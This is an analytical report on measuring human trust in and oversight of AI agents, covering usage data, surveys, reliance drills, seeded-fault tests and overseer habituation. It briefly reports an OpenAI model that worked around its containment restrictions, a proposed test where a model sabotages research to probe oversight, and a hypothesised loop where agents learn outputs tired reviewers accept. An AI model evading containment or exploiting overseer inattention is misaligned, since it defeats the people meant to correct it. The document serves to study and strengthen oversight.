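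Löffler concludes from a simulation that avoiding reversals in credit ratings can lose more information than checking borrowers only twice a year. When the simulated agency changed a rating only if a reversal was unlikely, the share of ratings that stayed the same for a year rose from 35% to between 38% and 87%, depending on how strict the agency was. In most settings, changes in the same direction became more common than reversals, although borrowers' quality followed the same random process as before. To keep the chance of a reversal within a year below 20%, the agency had to wait until quality had passed a grade boundary by 0.84, almost the full 0.91 width of a grade. In *Analyzing the Tradeoff between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, the rating agency Moody's accepts that more responsive ratings might predict better in the short term but could be substantially less stable.

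Damping also affects the measures. If B's company introduced a four-week dwell time in both directions, B could move at most two levels every four weeks, so its total movement would fall from 2.0 levels a week to 0.5 or less, even if its overseer still wanted to change the level every Monday. Falling movement is evidence of settling only if the rules stayed the same while it fell.

Rewarding people for stability carries a further risk. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, found that Moody's share price fell by an average of about 0.4% when the agency reversed a rating change made in the previous three months. Defaults by highly rated borrowers, arguably a worse failure, did not consistently lower the share price. Over 3,154 trading days, Moody's reversed a recent change on only 90 and followed a recent change with another in the same direction on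 827. An overseer whose bonus depended on making few reversals would have a similar reason to leave agent C at level 3.

### What corrupts the measure

Model updates can make consistent supervision look like oscillation. Suppose a company moves its agent from level 3 back to level 1 at every update, as a precaution, and then promotes it one level at a time. If the provider updates the model every four weeks, the agent loses two levels and regains two in each period. Total movement is 1.0 level a week for as long as the updates continue, and two moves in three are reversals. An analyst should start a new series at each update, or at least mark the moves that the update caused. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents in energy systems, would require a new validation whenever an agent's memory or tools change, so the analyst should log those dates too.

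Changes to the rules need the same treatment. In Löffler's data on Moody's, a new rating method changed the ratings of 44 financial institutions and some of their subsidiaries on a single day, which produced 56 reversals. Financial firms accounted for 48% of all reversals when he counted those 56 separately, but for 26% when he counted them as one event. If a company tightens its demotion threshold for 50 agents at once, any demotions that result should also count as one event, because they come from one decision.

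Planned moves can also inflate the count. For its two highest levels of autonomy, *A-CPES* requires periodic drills that withdraw the agent and measure whether staff can take over in time. The log should mark these drills as planned.

The mix of tasks has a surprisingly large effect on demotion. Take an agent that gets 98% of unit tests and 64% of infrastructure changes right, under the rule that demotes it after two failures in 20 tasks. If all 20 tasks are unit tests, its chance of demotion is 6%. If five are infrastructure changes, the chance rises to 67%, so its level would depend on the project schedule. Keeping a separate level for each skill, as Weber and Taneja do, or for each category of incident, as Malik does, removes most of this problem. But it also leaves fewer tasks per level, so it takes longer to gather enough evidence about each one. A record with few failures may just reflect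 easy work, which is presumably why *A-CPES* would base promotion on evidence from rare operating conditions rather than on accumulated running hours.

Velocity should be calculated separately for each overseer on each kind of task and combined only afterwards, preferably as a distribution. Pooling overseers first can make steady settings look like fluctuation. Suppose two developers share an agent in alternate weeks, and one always sets it to level 1 while the other always sets it to level 3. Neither ever changes their setting, but the agent's log is identical to B's. Averaging levels can also hide real changes. If one overseer moves her agent from 1 to 3 in the same week that another moves his from 3 to 1, their average level stays at 2. A team average velocity of 1.0 level a week could mean that everyone is still adjusting, or that half the team has settled and the other half is behaving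 like B's overseer.

The length of the window and the frequency of readings can change the result. Someone who recorded B's level only every second week would see either all 1s or all 3s, so the log needs to include every move. A short window is risky because quiet spells happen by chance. The 95% agent under the two-failure rule has a 40% chance of getting through three weeks without a demotion, and the chance of a quiet spell doesn't fall below 5% until it lasts ten weeks. A very long window hides recent changes. Over a year, A's total movement would average 0.04 levels a week, and a new swing in the last month would barely raise it. Successive windows of equal length, each with a reasonable number of tasks, limit both problems.

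Even the definition of a reversal depends on such choices. Löffler's study of Moody's counts a reversal only if it comes within three months of the earlier change, while deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, allows a year. deHaan also compared all outstanding ratings with only those that agencies had announced or explicitly reaffirmed. In simple comparisons with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, reversals became significantly rarer both during and after the crisis among the announced ratings, but only during it among all outstanding ratings. An analyst of agents faces the same choice between counting every week and counting only the weeks in which someone reviewed the level. If nobody reviewed it for two months, the lack of change could reflect neglect as easily as confidence.

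Finally, the steps between levels are unequal, so adding them up gives very different changes the same weight. In the *security autonomy matrix*, a five-level scale for AI in security work, a person performs every action at levels 0 and 1. The biggest jump in authority is from level 2 to level 3, where the AI first acts without a person approving each action. An agent that alternates between levels 0 and 1 has the same total movement as one that alternates between 2 and 3, but only the second repeatedly gains and loses the power to act without approval.

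An analyst could weight each step by the authority it adds, for example by the share of actions that the agent carries out without approval at each level. But that share also depends on the work, so the weights would be debatable. It is simpler to report how often the agent crossed each boundary between levels. A manager learns more from "six crossings between approval and independent action in 12 weeks" than from a total movement of 0.55.

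## What usage data from deployed agents show

Anthropic has published figures on how often Claude Code users let the agent act without their approval. These are averages over many users, so they don't show any one user's promotion or demotion velocity. But they cover hundreds of sessions of real work, far more than any of the experiments.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent doesn't wait for permission. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question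 or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely have to interrupt. With experience, they let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

The same figures could also mean, less reassuringly, that experienced users check less and correct more afterwards. A developer might answer her email while the agent works, look up ten minutes later, find that it has rewritten the wrong module, and stop it. Her interruption would count the same as one from a user who was watching and stopped the agent before its first edit.

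Users' reasons for interrupting don't show which of the two accounts is right. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A user who stops a slow agent was looking at the screen but hasn't caught a mistake. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they do so to correct the agent or supply missing context in only about 3% of turns, out of the 9% they interrupt.

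Some of the rise in interruptions must come from the shift to auto-approval, since there is more to interrupt when the agent runs freely, but the shift is unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose experience doesn't affect how often people interrupt within each mode, and sessions in both modes have the same number of turns. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approved sessions go from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. Such a large gap is unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more within at least one mode. They may be paying closer attention, or their tasks may be harder, which Anthropic mentions as a possibility.

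Better data could separate the two accounts.

| Data | If users have switched to monitoring | If users check less and correct later |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the agent's mistake to the interruption | Short, often before the mistake does any damage | Long, often after the agent has built on the mistake |
| Share of the agent's mistakes that users stop, on equally hard tasks | Steady or rising with experience | Falling with experience |
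| Accepted work that users later undo | Steady | Rising |
| Agent's output in view while it works | Usually | Seldom |

The most useful measure would be the share of mistakes that users stop, because an interruption rate is meaningless without the number of mistakes. Two developers might each interrupt nine turns in 100, always because of a serious mistake. If one developer's agent made ten such mistakes and the other's made 30, the first developer stopped 90% of them and the second stopped 30%.

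Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic treats this fall as a sign that people could give the agent more autonomy. It treats the rise in interventions among outside users as a sign of active monitoring. These interpretations could both be right, since the staff figures track change over time and the outside figures track change with experience. But if a rise and a fall can both be read as favourable, the number of interventions can't show whether oversight is adequate.

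### Who is left after 750 sessions

The curve for auto-approval compares people with different amounts of experience, and the people with 750 sessions are those who kept using the product. The curve can therefore rise without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use auto-approval and 80 never do. All 20 stay, but 50 of the other 80 get tired of the prompts and leave. If everyone works equally often, the share of auto-approved sessions rises from 20% to 40%.

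The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Someone who signed up on 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the study's publication on 18 February had averaged about five a day. Users' later sessions may also have run on newer models than their early ones, so the curve may partly result from better agents as well as growing experience. And since Claude Code asked for approval by default, some of the early rise may just reflect people finding the auto-approve setting they had wanted from the start.

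Even if no one had left, the average would reveal little about whether trust is settling. A 40% share could mean that trust has settled, with two users in five always auto-approving, or that it is still fluctuating, with every user auto-approving in two sessions out of five and going back to manual approval in between. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to follow the same people and publish how often each one changed mode.

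A changing user base may already have affected another of the study's measures, the length of the longest turns. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. After mid-January these turns shortened somewhat, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the new users, or a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work, may have changed the mix of turns. In that case the longest turns could have shortened without any established user trusting the agent less. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

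Anthropic concludes from these figures that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It relies partly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the estimate measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. The estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and a developer who closely supervises an agent on tasks it fails half the time is not being too cautious.

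### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Anthropic published several figures in August 2026 that seem to support different conclusions. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

Whether 97% is too high depends on how many requests should be refused. Suppose 30 requests in 1,000 are bad. A user who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, but so does a user who refuses 30 at random without reading them and catches only about one of the bad ones. If only five were bad, a user with a 97% approval rate would have refused at least 25 harmless requests, and a more discerning user would approve more.

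The rate also excludes every action taken without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. The 97% figure therefore underrepresents the users who least want to read prompts.

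Such rules could make the approval rate more informative if Anthropic tracked it for the same users over time. When a user exempts routine commands from approval, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average. If she reads them, she should approve a smaller share. If her rate stays at 97%, either the remaining requests are still nearly all harmless or she isn't reading them.

Anthropic takes the 39% as evidence that users examine plans more closely than commands. They probably do, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, while a command to list the files in a folder gives them little reason to object. The rejected plans do show that users don't approve everything by reflex. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers remains the better evidence of inattention to permission prompts, because the researchers knew which command the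 testers should have refused.

The 25% needs similar caution. It isn't a fall from the 40% in the February study, which covered only very experienced users and wasn't limited to how a session started. Some of these sessions also carry little risk. Anthropic offers a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, and a developer working on a disposable copy with no access to anything valuable loses little by skipping the prompts. The figure doesn't separate such sessions from those where someone skips the prompts on a live server.

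Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session out of 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval therefore didn't prevent all serious damage, but these figures don't establish that auto mode prevents more, because people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to production systems, and this alone could produce the gap.

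### When the default changes

All these figures predate 14 August 2026, when auto mode became the default on the individual and team plans unless a user or administrator had already set a different one. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Data from before and after the August change don't form a continuous series, because the setting no longer reflects the same decision. Before August, users whose sessions ran without prompts had acted to remove them, while those who still saw prompts may have wanted them or may never have opened the settings. Now users in manual mode have probably chosen it, but those in auto mode may not have chosen anything.

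In a hypothetical company of 100 developers, 30 have switched off step-by-step approval, 20 have deliberately kept it and 50 have never thought about it. If Anthropic then turns it off by default, the share working without it rises from 30% to 80%. The log shows 50 moves to greater autonomy within a few days, but one decision by Anthropic caused them all.

A developer who used to run her agent without checks gives it less freedom by accepting the new default, because the classifier can now block its actions. Claude Code also ignores any of her rules that are broad enough to permit any program. It automatically returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress.

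As with a model update, an analyst should begin a new series here, counting only active choices, such as switching back to manual mode or answering the one-time question that Anthropic shows to some users with another default. Enterprise customers offer a partial comparison, since auto mode initially remained optional for them. If they also moved towards auto mode after August, the default can't fully explain the increase elsewhere. But large companies differ from individual users in many ways, and their administrators can fix the setting for everyone.

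Reliance can also be measured without using the setting, for example by how much an agent does per instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The agent took about five actions per instruction in typical novice sessions and about 12 in typical expert sessions.

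Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the work and in the people doing it. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% before adjustment. The ratings also come from the same transcripts as the actions, so a long, productive session may have made its user look more expert. The data average fewer than two sessions per person, too few to show whether anyone delegated more as they learned. Actions per instruction could still be worth tracking before and after the change of default, though auto mode may raise the number by letting the agent work longer without a pause.

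### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic sells the product it is measuring, so independent evidence is useful even when the samples are much smaller. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at Microsoft about how much AI autonomy they would accept. They emailed 8,000 people and received answers complete and detailed enough to use from 448. The survey asked where developers wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models rated 1,535 responses about particular tasks on a five-level scale. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and their codes largely matched the models' ratings.

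The median answer was the middle level, at which AI does the work but the developer must approve the result before it takes effect. In 74% of responses, developers accepted that level or a lower one. In another 10%, they accepted AI decisions with an optional veto, and in 16% they accepted full automation. For design, planning, mentoring and communication, the median was lower, with AI limited to suggestions.

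This is compatible with the Claude Code data, in which most users had at some point waived permission checks, because the two sources measure different kinds of approval. A developer can let an agent run every command without her approval and still read the finished change before it goes into the product. She would count as auto-approving in the Claude Code data but be at the middle level of the survey's scale. Anyone who combines usage logs with surveys has to specify what the person is approving.

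Developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, which fits the February curve. An increase of one standard deviation in AI experience was associated with 29% higher odds of letting AI decide without requiring approval. Years of software experience made no detectable difference. This is also a comparison between people at one point in time, so developers who like autonomous tools may have used them more. Heavier task demands were associated with 20% higher odds, and one developer explained that there was "simply too much work to do", which is a reason to rely on AI more without trusting it more.

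The measured features of tasks and people explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers said they would accept. When Choudhuri and colleagues also allowed for lasting differences between individuals, the model explained 49%. A team's average is therefore a poor guide to any one member's preference. The data are stated preferences for the near future from one company that strongly promotes AI, and they don't show what these developers actually let their tools do.

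### Emails that nobody can take back

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found in *Assistant or Actor?* that one kind of agent action worried users far more than the others. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech each did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

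| Task | Trust | Wanted to be asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the text was adequate or good. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still expected a chance to review the message. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without authorisation. A log that recorded only whether the task succeeded would not show this regret.

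Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when its stakes are high. The assignment check had higher stakes than the email, yet trust in it hardly fell. However, the agent only identified the right file and left the submission to the student, so this task didn't test how people react when an agent takes a high-stakes action. The email task also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so worse results may explain some of the lost trust. The students were new to agents of this kind and had a single session of about 45 minutes, so the study can't show whether the reaction lasts.

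Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, asked ten people about similar decisions on two consecutive days. The participants used an agent to organise a simulated seminar series, inviting speakers, chasing replies and resolving clashes. They could correct its drafts and turn the corrections into rules for later use. Their self-rated reliance on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it send emails without confirmation rose from about 3 to 4.3, but hardly changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that those emails usually fall outside the rules.

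These ratings measure how reliant people felt and don't show whether they checked less. One participant, however, reported skimming other parts of the display because the system flagged anything it didn't know how to handle. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, the component that raises these flags was right 93% of the time, so it will sometimes fail to flag a message that needs a decision, and a user who skims may miss it too.

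Long and colleagues also had two doctoral students use the system for three real events, over four to 12 days each. Both had first spent at least two hours rehearsing with simulated speakers. They found the agent helpful and said that it needed less review over time. The set-up required them to keep the right to approve every action throughout, so the deployments can't show whether the students would have given the agent more autonomy. A log of autonomy levels would be flat, even though their trust was apparently growing.

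### Withdrawing a model and bringing it back

Organisations also expand and restrict agents' access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes one of the company's own models, which could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model sometimes worked around the restrictions meant to contain it, which OpenAI's tests before deployment had not predicted. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and later restored some of it.

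OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the session as a whole, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a bad result. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to look more closely. To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

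This promotion rested on better evidence than weeks without incident, because OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying known failures. But the replays were few, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the safeguards may have faced easier cases than the original ones. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention since access resumed "several weeks ago", but that is a short period, and the company would only know of the incidents it detected.

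OpenAI gives no dates for the pause or the return, so an outsider can't calculate how fast either happened. The level after the return is also hard to compare with the one before, because staff could use the model again but a monitor could now stop it mid-task, which gave it less autonomy than it had at first. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately strict and has since been tuning them to interrupt less often. Each adjustment gives the model a little more freedom, but a log that recorded only who had access would not show these increases.

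## Testing whether settled trust is deserved

Like the low correction rates discussed earlier, a falling rejection rate can mean either that the agent has improved or that the overseer is paying less attention. The autonomy level she has settled on doesn't show which, as was also true for agent C in the three-agent example.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found such a decline among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The paper attributes these changes to reviewers getting used to the agents' work and examining it less.

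The explanation is plausible. Approval of agents' code rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, so newer models writing better code can't alone account for the rise. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the projects weren't becoming more lenient in general. The typical change didn't get smaller either, though size is only a rough guide to difficulty. But none of these comparisons measures how many faults the code contained. Reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case they were right to approve more.

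### Two explanations for fewer overrides

If an overseer never rejects good work, her override rate (the share of the agent's actions she overrides) equals the agent's error rate times the share of errors she notices. A fall in her override rate from 6% to 2% could therefore mean that the agent is making fewer errors, that she is noticing a smaller share of them, or both.

| | Before | After, if the agent improved | After, if she checks less |
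|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 10% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Her catch rate | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Actions overridden | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that get through | 4% | 1.3% | 8% |

The override rate is the same in both cases, but six times as many errors get through if she has stopped checking carefully.

To tell the cases apart, a company needs an estimate of the agent's error rate that doesn't depend on her. A second expert could examine a random sample of the agent's actions, with plenty of time and without seeing her decisions. If the expert finds errors in 10% of the actions and she overrides only 2% of them, she is catching at most a fifth of the errors.

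This audit is enough in principle, but it is slow when errors are rare. If the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, the expert has to examine about 10,000 actions to find 100 errors to judge the overseer on. A company can get 100 test cases without that search by using seeded faults, which are errors that someone plants on purpose and makes harmless. Seeded faults don't show how often the agent makes errors on its own, so the company still needs some auditing.

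### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed making such tests a routine exercise. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes an AI system's output worse and observes whether the user follows it. They compare this to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. For an agent that runs commands or writes code, a drill could go like this:

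1. Choose a fault that the agent could plausibly produce, that the overseer could detect with the information she has, and that other experts agree is wrong.
2. Make it harmless. Approving a seeded command should do nothing, and software should hold back seeded code before it reaches the live product.
3. Insert it among ordinary requests at a random time, in the usual format.
4. Record whether she rejects it, how long she takes, what she checks and how many requests she has already handled that day. Also record how many good actions she rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch every seeded fault.
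5. Debrief her soon afterwards, show her what would have revealed the fault, and remove every trace of it.

Experts can find it hard to agree on what is wrong. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. The reviewers were simulated, but a drill built on disputed cases would probably measure an overseer's tolerance for risk as much as her attention.

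The second step matters most when a mistake can't be undone. In one of Hunter and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a deliberate medical error. The email system stops the doctor from sending that draft, and doctors can suspend the drills when a message is urgent. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. The same restriction seems sensible for a seeded "terraform destroy", since a fault in the safeguard could delete a real database.

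By their definition, a person over-relies on AI if she tries to follow its advice on a problem she would have solved better alone. A missed fault doesn't quite prove over-reliance, because she might have made the same mistake without the AI. An investigator would also need to know how she does on similar tasks alone.

Hunter and colleagues also outlined a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether one or two drills with feedback would reduce over-reliance, but they did not report running it. Since then, no organisation appears to have published results from reliance drills under that name.

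Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend inserting known-bad outputs into the stream of approval requests and tracking how many the overseers catch, alongside how often they override the agents. They also suggest replaying past near misses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related test for AI companies, in which a model deliberately tries to sabotage research and the company counts how many attempts its oversight detects. It rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate. Neither publication shows that anyone has adopted these practices. Anthropic did use a seeded fault in its test of permission prompts, but on paid testers rather than people doing their own work.

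### Planted threats at airports

Airports have much more experience with seeded faults. Their software adds images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of roughly 1–4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the image was planted.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more smuggled items, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is the best available evidence that catching seeded faults reflects the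 ability to catch real ones, although airport screening has much clearer right answers than most code reviews.

However, the scores exaggerated how well screeners did, because screeners caught planted images more often than smuggled items, of which they found 79%. Similarly, overseers who catch 90% of a company's seeded faults may catch fewer than 90% of real errors. Comparisons between overseers, or between one month and the next, are more trustworthy than the catch rate itself.

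One reason for the gap may be that some planted images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. After adjustment for how the images were chosen, 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of the images where the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it had added one to a bag.

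Where a fault appears can therefore matter as much as what it is. A command to delete a database would stand out in a unit-test task, but not during a server migration. Replaying an agent's real mistakes makes the test less artificial. But a company can only replay mistakes that somebody noticed, so its collection will lack the ones hardest to find.

Seeded faults also become less useful over time. As the airport's screeners caught more of the planted images, their scores bunched near the top, making it harder to tell good screeners from weak ones. They may have become better at finding threats, or they may have come to recognise the images. A company that kept reusing the same 20 faults would likewise not know whether a rising catch rate meant better checking or familiarity with the faults.

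### How many seeded faults a test needs

Suppose a developer catches three of 20 seeded faults. Her measured catch rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If she had caught all 20, her true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, by the formula used earlier for agents with no failures.

Even the wide interval can be useful. If her agent makes 50 errors a month and the seeded faults are about as hard to spot, she misses between 31 and 48 of them. Because she catches fewer than half, keeping the agent at a level that requires her approval offers much less protection than the company probably assumes. But the test can't show whether she is better or worse than a colleague who catches six of 20.

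Detecting a change takes far more faults. The number needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one Anthropic reported within sessions, n is about 103.

An overseer who handles 100 requests a day, one of them seeded, would need more than 200 working days to complete both conditions. At Hunter and colleagues' rate of one in 1,000, a doctor who sends 40 emails a day would face a drill every 25 working days and take about two years to reach 20 drills. By then the AI system would probably have changed several times.

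Combining the results of 20 overseers would cut the 200 days to about ten. But the result would apply to the team as a whole, so one person who approves everything could go unnoticed. The test would also need somewhat more than 103 faults per condition, because results from the same person are not independent.

Judging individuals is harder still. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 to 728 images in half a year, and in the last period no screener had seen enough. Hunter and colleagues would flag a user as potentially over-reliant after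 a single missed fault. That is reasonable if the flag only leads to a conversation about the fault, but one miss is far too little evidence for judging the person.

### How the tests change people

People who expect a test are likely to be more careful, so a week of drills may overstate how careful they are the rest of the year. Airports partly want this effect, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and planting threats makes them more common. If the drills never stop, the extra care becomes part of normal work, and the catch rate measures that work fairly. A company that stopped the drills after a good result could no longer rely on that result, because the drills helped produce it.

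People can also become too careful. Hunter and colleagues warn that they may start to reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that the company doesn't monitor. They also worry that staff will become anxious if a trick could come at any moment, and recommend monitoring morale.

Drills require some deception, because an overseer who knows which request is false isn't being tested. But she can know that drills take place. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that planted images measured their performance, and their scores still predicted results on the covert tests. Telling overseers that drills happen, but not when, seems the best compromise. It makes the drills a little less realistic, but staff who discovered a secret programme might never trust the debriefings.

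Familiarity with planted threats can also lead people to dismiss real ones. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. Similarly, a developer who has only seen alarming commands that turned out to be drills might not take a real one seriously.

### Warning signs in ordinary logs

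A company can also look for signs of declining attention without deceiving anyone. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi list several in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, though each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | The overseer has learned where to look |
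| Review time doesn't grow with the complexity of the work | Automatic tests cover more of the complex work |
| The overseer disagrees with the agent less over time | The agent has improved |
| She doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise | The agent already provides it |
| The agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as she tires | A model update changed its style |

The last two signs are the paper's own proposals. All five are cheap to monitor and could help a company decide whom to test with seeded faults, but they can't replace the test.

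Review time is especially easy to misread. *Habituation at the Gate* reports that the time to finish a review grew several-fold while detailed comments declined. The paper attributes this to changes waiting longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. A company that tracked only the total time would have concluded that its reviewers were becoming more thorough.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less informative once people are judged by it. For example, a reviewer who is judged on review time can leave the window open while doing something else.

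They also recommend seeded faults, which they call canaries, and treat missed ones as direct evidence of degraded judgement. But a miss doesn't show that the person used to be better at catching faults. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects in their first session with the researchers' agent. To show a decline, a company needs an earlier score on faults of similar difficulty.

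### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

The paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It applies to AI agents Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they no longer practise, and adds that an overseer who has lost skill approves more readily. If developers train the system on that overseer's approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that a tired person will accept, which would make careful review even harder.

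Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research on skill loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI, and a study of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which they describe as initial evidence. They also cite developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan. Some of their other support is anecdotal, including blog posts and a Reddit thread.

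This evidence makes it likely that using AI can weaken skills that overseers need, but it does not establish that months of overseeing agents lowers a person's catch rate. The paper contains no experiment of its own. The training loop is a hypothesis, and the paper does not report it happening in any deployed agent. The paper's recommendations, such as rotating overseers and having them regularly work without AI, draw on research in other settings, and nobody seems to have tested them all together on people who oversee agents.

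Some people expect the problem to fade as users adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. This shows that oversight is harder than searching, but not that people can't learn it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed far more silent defects after they had seen their first results. People may well adapt if they find out what they missed, which rarely happens in ordinary oversight but would happen in drills with a good debriefing.

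According to the paper, better explanations and logs are only part of the solution, although others expect them to be enough. Explanations take attention to read and can increase trust when it isn't deserved, and no interface can make up for a shift that is too long. The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues supports the point about explanations, since more detail about an aid's reasoning did not stop people from accepting bad advice from the more reliable aid.

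Good intentions alone would not make an agent safe to leave unchecked, because it can share its user's aims completely and still not know something important about the user's systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the objection that well-aligned agents won't need human oversight. They argue that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that agents trained on human ratings inherit the raters' lapses.

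### When more reviews give less protection

If attention is limited, sending an overseer more actions to review could make the system less safe. Turan built a simple model of this. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions proceed and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of reviews she has already done:

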